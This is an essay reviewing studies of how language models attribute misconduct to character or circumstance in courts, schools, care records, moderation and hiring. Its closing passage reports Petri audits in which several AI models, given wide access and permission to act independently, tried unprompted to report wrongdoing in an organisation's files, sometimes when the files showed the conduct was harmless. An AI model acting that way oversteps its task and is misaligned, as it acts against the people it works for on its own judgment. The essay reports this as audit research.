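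The image tasks give little evidence that prompting in Chinese makes models attend more to context in general. East Asians tend to draw more background objects than North Americans do, and Japanese people mention more of them than Americans when describing a scene. Image generators added more objects to landscapes when prompted in Chinese than in English (10.7 against 8.9), but language models prompted in Chinese mentioned fewer background objects when describing pictures (10.1 against 10.9). Researchers therefore can't infer from one such task how a model will explain misconduct in the same language.

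### One file in two languages

Suppose an international firm gives a model the warehouse file in English and then in Chinese. The English output attributes the worker's signature to his dishonesty, while the Chinese output attributes it to the manager's threat. The difference could come from a translation problem, a reasonable inference about the place, or a pattern learned from the training text.

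Translation is the simplest explanation and probably the easiest to overlook. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* (2026) asked models to rate people and AI in English and Chinese. Translating the Chinese terms back into English showed that two had shifted in meaning. The Chinese word for "productive", for example, stressed efficiency more than output. The study could not separate the effect of language from that of wording for those two qualities. A translator would change the evidence in a misconduct file by turning a threat into a "request" or a false entry into an "incorrect" one.

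The model might also infer from the language where the events happened, which can justify a different answer. How much a signature reveals about a worker depends on how many honest workers would give in to the threat. Finding another job may be much harder in one country than in another, so a fair judge could draw different conclusions from the same signature in each.

But a file's language doesn't reliably show where the events happened. Translating the file into Chinese doesn't make a worker in a Manchester warehouse more afraid of losing his job. Zhang gives the example of Singapore and Malaysia, where many people speak English but the culture is more collectivist than in the United States, the source of much English training text. A model that treated every English file as American would misjudge an employee in Singapore.

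The firm could vary language and location separately by submitting the Manchester case and an otherwise identical Shanghai case in both languages, after checking the translations. Each time, it should also ask the model how many workers out of 100 would sign under the threat. If the estimate changes with the location, the model may be using relevant knowledge, which the firm can check. If the judgement changes with the language while the location and the estimate stay the same, nothing in the case justifies the difference.

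How much a difference in attribution matters depends on how the explanation is used. People who attribute a crime more to character tend to blame the offender more, punish more severely, and expect more reoffending and less benefit from rehabilitation, according to earlier research summarised in *Not That Important Why You Did It*. Models may not follow the same pattern, since those in the kidney study held patients responsible without penalising them. A shift of 0.2 points on a rating scale might change no decisions, or only close ones. None of the three studies of Chinese and English prompts measured blame or punishment, so they don't show whether a worker would fare worse when the prompt is in English.

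### Whose answer is correct

A developer who wanted to remove the difference would have to choose a standard. One option is to make the model agree with the average speaker of each language. The model could then reach different verdicts on the same man from the English and Chinese files, and this inconsistency would be deliberate.

Another option is to use one population's average for everybody, which existing models may already come close to doing. *Which humans?* (2023) compared models with large cross-cultural datasets and found that they performed psychological tasks most like people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance weakened as populations grew more distant from these societies, with a correlation of −0.70. The models it tested are now old, but the finding is a reason to ask which humans a researcher means when they say a model "agrees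 with humans" about blame.

The difference between the averages for American and Indian adults doesn't show which group is right, if either is. Averages also hide disagreement within a country, as the election study's did until its researchers separated Soong's supporters from everyone else.

Part of the disagreement is factual. If Koreans and Americans make different predictions about who will lend the bus fare, researchers can settle the question by counting who does. The right answer may vary between societies, because a threat or a social duty may influence behaviour more in one than in another. Where they do have more influence, an observer who gives circumstances more weight would be making better use of the evidence.

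Knowing how many people would do the same thing doesn't settle how much blame a person deserves. Two people could agree that half of honest workers would sign and still disagree about whether obeying a manager excuses the man who did. One might think loyalty to an employer is a serious obligation, while the other thinks nothing outweighs a colleague's safety. An institution that judges misconduct has to decide such questions in its own rules and be able to defend its answers to the people it judges. If it leaves them to a model, the answers could depend on the language of the report.

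## Courts, schools and social services

Courts, schools and social services put explanations of misconduct in writing and keep them for years. For example, a probation officer tells a judge why a teenager stole a car. A language model that assists one of these institutions reads these explanations as part of the case, and may have been trained on many similar ones. If the officials who wrote them gave too much weight to character, the model could repeat their error without adding any of its own.

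### Explanations in official files

*Racial Disparities in Official Assessments of Juvenile Offenders* (Bridges and Steen, 1998) examined 233 reports that probation officers in three counties of a western American state wrote for juvenile courts. Each report describes a young person's history, and most end with an estimate of the risk of reoffending and a recommended sentence. The officers explained Black youths' offences more by attitude and personality, and white youths' offences more by their surroundings. These explanations helped account for differences in predicted reoffending and recommended sentences, even after the researchers adjusted for the offence and the youth's record. According to the ACLU of Washington's summary, Black youths received more severe sanctions as a result.

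A racial gap in predictions can arise this way even if officers treat all youths with the same explanation alike. Suppose that, regardless of race, they predict reoffending for 60% of youths whose offences they attribute to attitude and 30% of those whose offences they attribute to surroundings. If they cite attitude for 70% of Black youths and 40% of white youths, they will predict reoffending for 51% of Black youths (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30) and 42% of white youths. A model that applied the same rule to the explanations in the files would reproduce the whole gap. An auditor who changed only the youth's race in the prompt would not detect it, because the gap comes from how the officer described the offence.

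The study is direct evidence that officers' explanations differed by the youths' race, the kind of difference *Talent or Luck?* looked for in models. It doesn't show which explanations were wrong. The officers may have blamed Black youths' character too much, excused white youths too readily, or both.

Parole boards provide similar evidence. O'Toole (2014) cites Carroll and Payne (1977), alongside Weiner, for the idea that people's reactions to a crime depend on the locus, stability and controllability of its cause. Carroll (1978) looked for this pattern in real decisions in *Causal Attributions in Expert Parole Decisions*. After each of 272 hearings, members of Pennsylvania's parole board wrote down what they thought had caused the offence. They recommended release more readily when the cause seemed temporary rather than lasting. They were apparently trying to predict future crime, leaving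 punishment to the judge.

In *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, Carroll, Wiener and colleagues (1982) sorted the same answers into five causes: the person, drugs, alcohol, money and environment. Prisoners whose crimes the board blamed on the person, drugs or alcohol got worse forecasts and recommendations than those whose crimes it blamed on money or environment. The type of cause accounted for 15.8% of the variation in how well board members expected prisoners to do under supervision and 8.5% of the variation in their recommendations. Adjusting for the crime and the prisoner's record, employment and conduct in prison hardly changed this.

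Drug and alcohol problems tend to predict failure on parole, so board members could reasonably treat an addiction as a warning. But in a one-year follow-up of 838 released prisoners, the board's forecasts overall were virtually unrelated to what happened. The board had refused parole to some of the prisoners it thought riskiest, which would weaken any correlation among those released, but it had refused only about 15% of the prisoners on whom it reached a decision. A statistical formula based on the case data predicted outcomes better than the board did.

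Agreement with officials is a flawed test of a model, because a model could match a parole board perfectly and still be no better than the board at predicting who will reoffend. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, compares recommendations by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases.

Pennsylvania board members spent five to ten minutes reading a typical case and relied on a one- or two-page summary by a staff member, the case analyst. In an earlier experiment, Carroll had added or removed a sentence in which the analyst called the prisoner a good or poor risk, without changing the rest of the case. The sentence changed both the board members' estimates of risk and their recommendations. A model that writes such summaries could have the same influence.

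Offenders who blame their own character are not always judged more harshly for it. In *A cultural explanation for parole decisions in the United States*, Telidevara, Boyd and Park had 512 white Americans act as parole commissioners. The participants thought candidates who attributed their crimes to their own disposition were less likely to reoffend than those who cited circumstances. In 183 real hearings, candidates who won parole had also used more dispositional language about their offences. One possible reason is that a prisoner who says "I was selfish" seems to be accepting responsibility, whereas "He is selfish" from an official sounds like a prediction about how the prisoner will behave.

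A commissioner who rewarded dispositional explanations from everyone could also favour white candidates. White Americans who imagined themselves as parole candidates preferred these explanations, while members of racial and cultural minorities had no preference or favoured situational ones. The real hearings show only a correlation, since better-prepared candidates might have both used dispositional language and made a stronger case in other ways. Still, a model trained on past parole decisions could learn to penalise prisoners for mentioning their circumstances, even when they told the truth.

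### When the defendant speaks

Human jurors allow for some pressures more easily than others. In *Just as I Expected*, mock jurors recognized that a long interrogation might lead to a false confession, but they did not account for the subtler influence of expectations on a suspect.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, Wu (2026) tested how simulated jurors respond when defendants describe the pressures on them. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, and a practising lawyer checked them. In one, a woman fatally stabs her partner during a fight in her flat, after he has sent her threatening messages. Each case has two alternative defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who doesn't. Both make a statement of about 15 sentences that offers a justification, appeals to the jurors' feelings, expresses remorse, or combines these. Twenty models played 12 jurors of varied backgrounds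 and politics, and chose a verdict with and without the statement.

A legal expert ranked the possible verdicts by severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15. After the statement, the average severity rose for 15 of the 20 models. The changes were modest, ranging from a fall of 0.55 points for Gemini 3 Flash to a rise of 0.59 for Qwen3, and each model left between 68% and 86% of its verdicts unchanged.

Twelve people without legal training judged 25 of the cases in the same way, and their verdicts became harsher too. The table compares their verdicts with those of some of the models on the same 25 cases.

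| Juror | Average change in severity | Verdicts that became more lenient | Verdicts that became harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.29 | 13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.50 | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.11 | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.65 | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.87 | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3 | +0.92 | 11% | 22% |

Twelve of the 20 models became harsher by a larger margin than the people did. The comparison is rough because it covers so few people and cases, but it suggests that a plea can backfire with both models and people.

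Wu's explanation is that jurors may take remorse as an admission of guilt. To test this, the lawyer rated each statement's emotional force and remorse from 1 to 5, and Wu estimated how strongly each rating was associated with a change in the verdict's severity. More remorse was associated with more lenient verdicts in a sizeable minority of models and with harsher ones in Grok and a few GPT models. About half of the models showed no clear association. Among the human jurors, more remorse was associated with harsher verdicts and more emotional force with milder ones. The explanation therefore fits the human jurors better than it fits most of the models.

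A juror who convicts after hearing an apology may also be reasoning sensibly. "I'm sorry he died, I only wanted him to stop" is evidence that the speaker committed the act, and the juror can conclude this without thinking any worse of the defendant's character.

The statements also described circumstances, such as fear and threats, which sometimes led to more lenient judgments. In one case, a woman facing a charge connected with a murder weapon explained that she had been protecting her family from retaliation. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a juror, convicted her without the statement but acquitted her with it. However, each statement mixed circumstances with regret, emotion and admissions, so the overall change in severity can't show how much weight the models gave to the circumstances alone.

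Defendants also have a reason to exaggerate the pressure on them, so a juror might reasonably doubt the excuse. A tester could write three versions of the warehouse case, with the manager's threat reported in the worker's own statement, captured in a recorded phone call, or left out. If the model judged the worker more leniently only when the threat was recorded, it would be discounting the worker's statement. If neither account of the threat made its judgment more lenient, it would be ignoring the threat itself.

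The most consistent influence in the juror study was the political match between juror and defendant. Wu gave each juror a political score from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal), gave each defendant a score for which side would sympathise more with their background, and multiplied the two. A defendant at +3 has a match of 12 with a liberal juror at +4 and −12 with a conservative juror at −4. For most models, the response to the statement was more favourable when the match was higher. Conservative jurors also gave harsher verdicts than liberal ones.

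This resembles the group version of the attribution error, but the study measured verdicts rather than explanations. The models were also told that their role's background might affect their decision. The result is therefore evidence of how models play partisan jurors, which is useful to a lawyer rehearsing a trial, but it is much weaker evidence of how models without an assigned persona would judge a defendant.

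### Victims and prestige

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, used a simpler test of inferences about character. Five models read about Lucia, a student who lends her iPad to a classmate. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia behaves the same way in both, so a fair judge has no reason to rate her character differently.

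People in an earlier experiment with a similar story rated the victim's character half a point higher on a nine-point scale. DeepSeek V3.1 raised its rating by the same amount, and the other four models raised theirs by between 0.7 and 1.9 points. This is the closest of the court results to correspondence bias, but the models inferred good things about Lucia's character, and she had done nothing wrong. Each figure is also an average of ten answers to a single story.

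A second story concerned a sexual assault. In earlier research, people thought less of a victim who had at first consented to intimacy than of one who had not. Liu reports no such penalty among the models, but only the two ChatGPT models answered both versions of the story. They gave the victim the highest possible rating each time, so the test could hardly have detected a difference.

The study also varied prestige. In a discrimination case, the models made a prestigious company pay between 1.6 and about 3 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with 3 times in human cases. In an embezzlement case, DeepSeek gave a doctor a sentence about a year longer than a receptionist's, while the sentences from the three other models that answered differed by at most about three months, in either direction. A longer sentence for the doctor could also reflect duty rather than prestige, since a doctor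 who steals from patients arguably betrays a stronger duty to them, and obligation is a legitimate part of blame.

### Changing one fact in a real case

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ordinary court files, which studies using invented stories don't cover. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial, producing 177,100 versions of the facts. They left out combinations in which the law makes the detail relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

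With the models' randomness at its minimum, changing a detail changed the outcome in more than 15% of cases on average. Some of these changes were probably noise, so the researchers also checked whether each detail pushed sentences in a consistent direction. They compared each case with its altered versions, using the logarithm of the sentence in months. Across 96 such tests, about ten would look significant by chance at the threshold they used. Fourteen of the 15 models in the main analysis had significantly more than that.

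When a defendant's sex or household registration affected the sentence, the models usually gave shorter sentences to women and longer ones to people from rural areas. Earlier research found both patterns in human courts. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also tended to show more bias, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' disparities along with their sentencing habits.

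The models also missed the real sentence by an average of 65 months, and their average percentage error was 219%. A sentence can be at most 100% too short, so an average this high means that some were far too long. A few minor cases can raise the average a lot, since giving three years for a six-month offence is an error of 500%. The errors are evidence that these models were sometimes much harsher than judges. They aren't evidence that blaming character made the models harsh, because nobody asked them why the defendants had offended.

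An audit of this kind can count attention to circumstances as unfairness. The defendant's wealth affected sentences in 10 of 13 models. A model might give a poor thief a shorter sentence than a rich one because the poor thief probably stole out of need. The audit would record this as bias, but it might count in the model's favour on a test of dispositional bias. Someone has to decide first whether need should reduce the penalty for that offence.

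Disparities can also appear when a model is not told which group someone belongs to. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked them to judge the writer. In a hypothetical trial where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of Standard American English 62.1% of the time. They also associated African American English with more negative traits.

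That experiment is closer to the subject than most audits, because the models inferred character from something that isn't evidence of character. It didn't test whether they discounted an excuse, since the texts described no offence and no circumstances that might excuse one. The models, which included GPT-2 and GPT-4, are now several generations old, so the figures don't show how current systems behave.

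### Recognising mitigating circumstances

Courts in many countries must consider mitigating circumstances when they pass sentence. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do so when they write judgments. The models received a Chinese court's findings of fact and wrote the reasoning and the decision. The criminal part of the benchmark contains 1,022 real cases from 2019 to 2024.

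For each defendant, the researchers checked whether the model and the real court agreed on whether there was at least one mitigating circumstance. They scored the answers with macro-averaged F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the groups of defendants with and without such a circumstance equal weight, whatever their sizes. If 90 of 100 defendants had one, a model that always answered yes would be right 90% of the time but score only 0.47. Seven of the nine models scored between 0.96 and 0.97. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.88, and WisdomInterrogatory, a specialised legal model, scored 0.37.

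Most of the models score very well, but their scores have little to do with the pressures that lead people to offend. The examples of mitigating circumstances are surrender, confession, remorse, restitution, compensation and the victim's forgiveness, all of which come after the crime. The score also depends on a single yes or no for each defendant, so a model that mentioned a warehouse worker's confession but ignored the threat that led him to offend would get full marks.

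Recognising a circumstance is also different from giving it enough weight. The benchmark scores the length of a prison sentence as

similarity = 1 − |a − b| ÷ max(a, b)

where a is the model's sentence and b is the court's. If the court gave 12 months and the model gave 16, the similarity is 0.75. The seven models that recognised mitigation so reliably scored between 0.72 and 0.79 on punishment. A sentence of 9 months would also have scored 0.75 against the court's 12, so these figures don't show whether the models made too much allowance or too little.

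Remorse counts in the defendant's favour in the Chinese court, while in the juror study it sometimes counted against him. These results are compatible because the Chinese court has already established what the defendant did, so remorse affects only the penalty. A juror is still deciding what he did, and an apology is evidence of that. A model that drafts both verdicts and sentences would need to treat the same apology as evidence against the defendant in the verdict and as a reason for leniency in the sentence.

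### Behaviour plans in schools

Teachers can now ask a model for a plan to manage a pupil who keeps hitting classmates or disrupting lessons. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested such plans in a risk assessment of AI teacher assistants published in August 2025. Its testers gave tools from Google and MagicSchool the same description of a struggling pupil and changed only the name, using 50 names that Americans associate with white people and 50 with Black people.

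Few of the plans looked objectionable when read alone, but across the whole set the testers found differences in tone and advice. The plans for white-coded names emphasized support and encouragement more. A teacher who asks for a plan for a single pupil would have no way to notice these differences. Both companies said they couldn't reproduce the result, and Google switched off a shortcut to its tool while it ran more tests.

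Because the descriptions are identical, this is a reasonable test of whether a name changes the advice. But names can suggest social class as well as race, and a tool's plans vary somewhat each time. Testers would need to generate many plans for each name to rule out chance, and have people score them without seeing the names.

The test provides direct evidence about unequal treatment but only indirect evidence about attribution. A teacher may recommend firmer discipline because she thinks a boy is aggressive by nature, or because she thinks he might hurt somebody that day. To find out whether a tool gives too little weight to circumstances, testers could add a cause to the description, such as bullying at lunchtime or work that is too difficult, and check whether the plan addresses it. They could then see whether the tool responds to the bullying as readily for Lakeesha as for Annie.

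If the tool always recommended rewards for good behaviour and never suggested dealing with the bullies, it would treat pupils the same whatever their names, but it would still attribute the whole problem to the child in every case.

### Summaries of care records

Social workers use language models to condense long records and recorded conversations into notes. The model can affect the outcome without judging anyone. A busy manager may read only the summary, just as Pennsylvania's parole board depended on a page or two from the case analyst. Anything the summary leaves out is then unlikely to affect the decision.

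Sam Rickman tested for one kind of omission in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). He took the records of 617 older people from a London council, made a male and a female version of each, and had several models summarise both. Google's Gemma put more emphasis on health problems in its summaries of the male versions, and used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often in them. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

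In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as living alone with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. Given the same record with the sex changed, it described a woman who was independent despite her limitations and could look after herself. The second summary replaces much of her situation with a favourable description of how she copes. A council that read it might give her less help, even though nothing in it insults her.

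Rickman's study concerns needs rather than misconduct, and its main finding is a difference between the sexes, but the same method would work for a file about wrongdoing. Suppose a mother misses three appointments with a social worker, and the record explains that she works nights and the bus service has stopped. The summary "She missed three appointments and did not engage with the service" would be accurate about her attendance, but "did not engage" would sound like a fact about her attitude. A reader of the summary couldn't correct that impression, because it omits the night shifts and the loss of the bus service.

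A tester could list the acts and circumstances in each full record and count how many of each survive:

loss = share of acts kept − share of circumstances kept

If a record contains 10 acts and 10 circumstances, and the summary keeps 8 acts and 4 circumstances, the loss is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A model that shortened everything evenly would have a loss of about zero. Some circumstances matter more than others, so someone who knows the case should also mark the ones that could change the decision. If the test included files in which the circumstances make the conduct look worse, such as repeated warnings, it would show whether the model drops circumstances in general or mainly those that favor the person.

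The tester should also record trait words that appear in the summary but not in the file. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* used parole cases that gave no details of the crime and described the prisoner with words such as "corrupt" and "arrogant". Attributing such traits to the prisoner predicted people's punishment decisions. A summariser that turns "missed three appointments" into "unreliable" could therefore affect a decision even if it keeps every fact.

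### Predicting crime from personality

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime. Profiling means automatically processing personal data, such as someone's address, income or family, to evaluate them. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

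The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. A system that predicted theft from a personality questionnaire alone would be illegal, but one that predicted reoffending from a person's convictions and a probation officer's remarks about his attitude probably would not be, even though the remarks could decide a close case. The ban also applies only to criminal offences, so it doesn't stop a school from using a model to predict which pupils will misbehave.

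Many systems not covered by the ban fall into the Act's high-risk category, including certain tools for assessing the risk of reoffending, helping judges interpret facts and apply the law, deciding who receives essential public benefits, and evaluating students. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in courts and schools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

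A tool that only summarises a file may avoid the high-risk duties, because the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks. The exemption doesn't apply if the tool profiles people, so the rules a developer has to follow could depend on whether a care summary that calls someone "unreliable" counts as profiling.

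## Content moderation, hiring and workplace reporting

A website's moderation system may see only one comment, a recruiter one page of employment history, and an AI agent inside a firm whatever files it opens. Unlike a court, which normally hears from the accused before deciding, they may have only these records, which usually show what somebody did but often leave out why. The available studies of models in these jobs mostly measure how accurately they label things or how readily they act, which reveals less about whether they give character too much weight.

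### Trolling by ordinary people

Trolling includes insults, swearing, provocation and other behaviour that breaks the rules of an online discussion. One popular explanation is that a few unpleasant people do most of it. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a bad mood or a hostile discussion could lead ordinary people to troll.

In their experiment, 667 people in the United States took a five-minute quiz and then commented on an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders. Some got easy questions, while others got hard ones, averaged 1.9 correct answers out of 15, and were then told that the average was supposedly eight. On a mood questionnaire, people who took the hard quiz reported feeling angrier and more tense. The first three comments under the article were either civil or abusive. Two experts, who didn't know which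 version a participant had seen, then judged the participants' 791 posts. The table shows the share the experts classed as trolling.

| | Civil comments first | Abusive comments first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

The researchers decided who got which version, so differences in character probably don't explain these gaps. The 35% rate in the mildest condition is high, partly because the experts counted sarcasm and irrelevant remarks and partly because everyone had to post something. People who comment by choice may react differently.

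The researchers therefore also examined 16.5 million posts on CNN.com from December 2012 to August 2013. Readers had flagged 3.5% of them, usually as abusive, and 26% of the flagged posts came from people with no flagged posts in earlier discussions. The surrounding conversation had a large effect. When someone new to a thread wrote its fifth post, readers flagged it 2% of the time if they had flagged none of the first four, 7% if one, and 49% if all four.

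These rates measure Kelley's consensus cue. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 newcomers are habitual offenders, who would draw a flag in any thread. In a calm thread, 20 of every 1,000 newcomers draw flags, so half of those flagged are habitual offenders. In the worst threads, 490 of every 1,000 draw flags, so only about 2% of those flagged are habitual offenders. The example assumes that the same sort of people join both kinds of thread. Some people probably seek out quarrels, so a flag in a bad thread may be stronger evidence of a habitual offender than the example suggests.

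### Discussion or history

Cheng and colleagues then tried to predict which posts readers would flag. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a random flagged post above a random unflagged one (0.5 for guessing).

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Previous posts in the discussion | 0.74 |
| The user's overall history of flagged posts | 0.66 |
| The user's identity | 0.66 |
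| The user's recent posts in other discussions | 0.60 |
| Topic of the article | 0.58 |
| Time of day and day of the week | 0.53 |
| Previous posts and recent posts together | 0.77 |
| Everything | 0.78 |

The discussion predicted flags better than the user's record did. Once the program had the discussion and the user's recent posts, the rest of the record improved its predictions almost not at all. For users with no flagged or deleted posts, predictions that ignored the discussion scored below 0.56.

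The comparison does not fully separate situation from character. The researchers treat a user's recent posts as a sign of mood, but a post flagged the night before could equally be a sign of character. The data on previous posts in a discussion also include whether the same user wrote them. A reader who arrives to flag one comment may flag its neighbours too, which would make the discussion look more influential than it is. The CNN analysis also left out banned users, whose records would probably have been the most informative. The experiment is better evidence that situations cause trolling, while the archive mainly shows that trolling extends well beyond a few repeat offenders.

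Cheng and colleagues link their results to the fundamental attribution error. Moderators who think trolls cause all trolling will expect bans to end it, but a ban leaves the hostile thread in place for the next person. The researchers also recognize that some people are habitual offenders. They cite earlier work that found two groups of banned users: those whose posts moderators had deleted all along, and those whose posts moderators began deleting shortly before the ban.

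A system that scores each comment alone and suspends an account after, say, three flags can't separate those groups well. Three flags during one evening's heated argument count the same as three flags in calm threads over three months. The count measures how often the person offended, but not whether most people in the same threads did too.

### Showing the model the conversation

The evidence is mixed on whether giving a model the rest of the conversation helps it detect hate speech. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews earlier work in which context such as article titles and previous comments improved scores by two to six points in some studies, but made little difference or lowered them in others.

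In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women. For many of the posts, GPT-4o wrote one comment to go before and one to go after. Existing moderation tools agreed with people from the group concerned 63.6% of the time on the whole test set and 59.6% of the time on posts with added comments. These figures don't compare the same posts with and without comments, so the posts with comments may have been harder to judge for other reasons.

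When people also saw the surrounding conversation, they labelled more posts about Muslims, women and Black people as toxic, and fewer posts about the other groups. Context can therefore make a remark worse as well as excuse it, and a model that became more lenient whenever it saw more of a discussion would misjudge some of these posts.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a study of 1.25 million news comments, found that all seven language models tested were at least somewhat more likely to call a harmless comment toxic if it contained "you" or similar words. Claude Haiku 5.5 called 12% of harmless comments toxic when they contained no such words and 51% when they contained four or more. A single human rater made the same mistake 6% and 10% of the time. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

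The error concerns wording, not character, but it most affects people in long exchanges, who naturally address each other. A second-person word appeared in 23% of harmless comments that opened a thread and 61% of those six or more replies down. At Haiku's error rates, someone who wrote ten harmless comments full of "you" could expect about five flags, compared with about one for someone who avoided the word. A three-strike rule would suspend the first person even though their comments were harmless. The researchers were testing Haiku as a research tool, not as a live moderator, but a moderator with the same error rates would have the same problem.

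When Haiku was shown the comment each reply was answering, its tendency to wrongly find more toxicity deeper in a thread grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of reply.

In the crowd's labels, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one. This link was weaker in the labels from every model that could see the comment being answered, but stronger in the labels from people who could see it. The models may have been more lenient than people toward provoked replies, which would weaken the link. But flagging more replies to harmless comments would also weaken it, and Yue and Vance didn't ask for reasons.

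None of these studies measures dispositional bias directly, because none had a model explain why someone wrote a comment or judge whether that person was likely to do it again. A direct test would present the same rude reply after an insult and after a polite question, and have the model make both judgments each time. Tests should also vary the writer's dialect, since the mock-trial experiment with African American English showed that dialect alone can change how a model judges someone's character.

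A moderator can also judge a user's character later, from labels the model has already applied. Suppose a woman answers three insults with one of her own, and the model receives only her reply. It accurately labels the reply "harassment", and the site records a strike. After this happens twice more, a moderator opens her account, sees the three strikes but not the threads they came from, and decides that she is a repeat offender. She can appeal against each label, but she did write the comments. She needs to contest the moderator's conclusion about her, and the appeal form may not let her do that.

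### Gaps, dismissals and convictions

Employers have a legitimate interest in what applicants are like, so the purpose of assessing them is often to infer something about their character. But a gap in employment, a dismissal or a conviction can have causes that have little to do with character. A man may have been out of work for two years because no employer would keep him, or because his mother was dying.

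*BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether a candidate with an employment gap performs as well in the job as one without. It also tested the opposite statement, to detect models that agree with any statement they are given. Overall, the answers from all ten leaned towards the view that such candidates perform as well, with Gemini 3 Flash's leaning furthest. Three models' answers did not support that view under one of the two wordings.

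This result does not support the idea that models have a low opinion of people with gaps in their CVs, but a model's opinion of candidates in general is a weak guide to how it will score a particular CV. In the kidney study, models judged patients responsible but did not act on that judgment. Here, models could say that candidates with gaps perform as well as others and still score them lower. That view may also be wrong, since the researchers knew of no published study that had established whether candidates with gaps perform as well once hired.

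*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) comes closer to a real decision because it had a model score freelancers for particular projects. The model marked down freelancers who charged less than the recruiter had offered about as heavily as those with the wrong skills. One of its comments was that a freelancer's "rate is below the offer, which may indicate limited experience".

The model attributed the freelancer's low price to a lack of ability, which is a dispositional explanation. The freelancer may instead live somewhere cheap or need work this week. The explanation could still be right, because inexperienced people often charge less, but judging it would require data on what experienced freelancers charge. It also may not be why the model gave a lower score. The model marked down people who charged too much as well, so it may have scored freelancers on how close their price was to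 the recruiter's figure and generated the explanation afterwards.

Neither study tested dismissals or criminal records, and neither checked whether giving a reason changes the score. A tester could adapt the three-version test suggested earlier for defendants' statements. One version of the warehouse worker's next job application would say only that his last employer dismissed him for a false safety entry. The second would add his own account of the threat, and the third would add a tribunal's finding that the threat was real.

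A fair test should include some applicants with poor excuses. For criminal records, one version could state only the offence and another could add the mitigation that the sentencing judge accepted, with the sentence and the time since the offence the same in both.

A mistake in hiring is hard for the applicant to detect. An application form may ask for dates and reasons for leaving but provide only one line for the answer. The model turns that line into part of a score, and a recruiter with 300 applications may read only the top 20. The worker then receives a rejection that doesn't mention the dismissal. He can't correct an inference he doesn't know about, and if several employers use the same model, it may make the same inference each time he applies.

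### Personality from a conversation

Employers might hope to learn more from an interview than from a form. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had three models read interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the models' personality ratings with 518 complete sets of answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire, which participants filled out in the same session.

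The highest correlation for any item was 0.27, for GPT-4.1 Mini's ratings of whether a person "tends to be lazy", so those ratings accounted for about 7% of the variation in how people described themselves. Among the five broad traits, the highest was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded 0.15 in the main comparison. Agreement beyond chance was close to zero.

Less text made the ratings worse. When GPT-4o mini had about 100 words of an interview, most of its correlations were below 0.06. With about 1,000 words, the correlations reached 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and using the full interview did not improve them. Covering letters are usually much shorter than 1,000 words, and online comments are usually even shorter.

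The ratings were nevertheless very stable. Over three runs, GPT-4o mini's conscientiousness scores had a reliability of 1.00, the highest possible value. An employer who reran the system to check it would get the same scores and might take this as a sign of accuracy.

On the broad traits, the models often rated people too favorably, putting far too many in the top group for agreeableness and conscientiousness. The results suggest that a model will confidently describe a person's character from material that reveals little about it, but they don't suggest that models default to harsh judgments.

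The questionnaire may explain some of the weakness, because it has only two items for each trait and people don't always describe themselves accurately. Zhu and colleagues also didn't ask human readers to rate the same interviews. But an employer who wanted to reject applicants for laziness would need much stronger evidence. The EU's ban on predicting crime from personality would not cover such a hiring system.

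### Reporting wrongdoing at work

In moderation and hiring, people ask the model for a judgement, but an AI agent working through a firm's files may make one unprompted. Anthropic examined this with Petri, a testing tool it released in October 2025. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays everyone in it, a second model responds, and a third grades the transcript.

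In these tests, the model worked for a fictional organisation on a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting. The files included information about wrongdoing. Several models tried to report it when they had suitable tools, wide access to information and explicit permission to act independently. They sometimes tried to report conduct even when the files showed clearly that it was harmless, such as a company putting clean water into the ocean or sugar into sweets.

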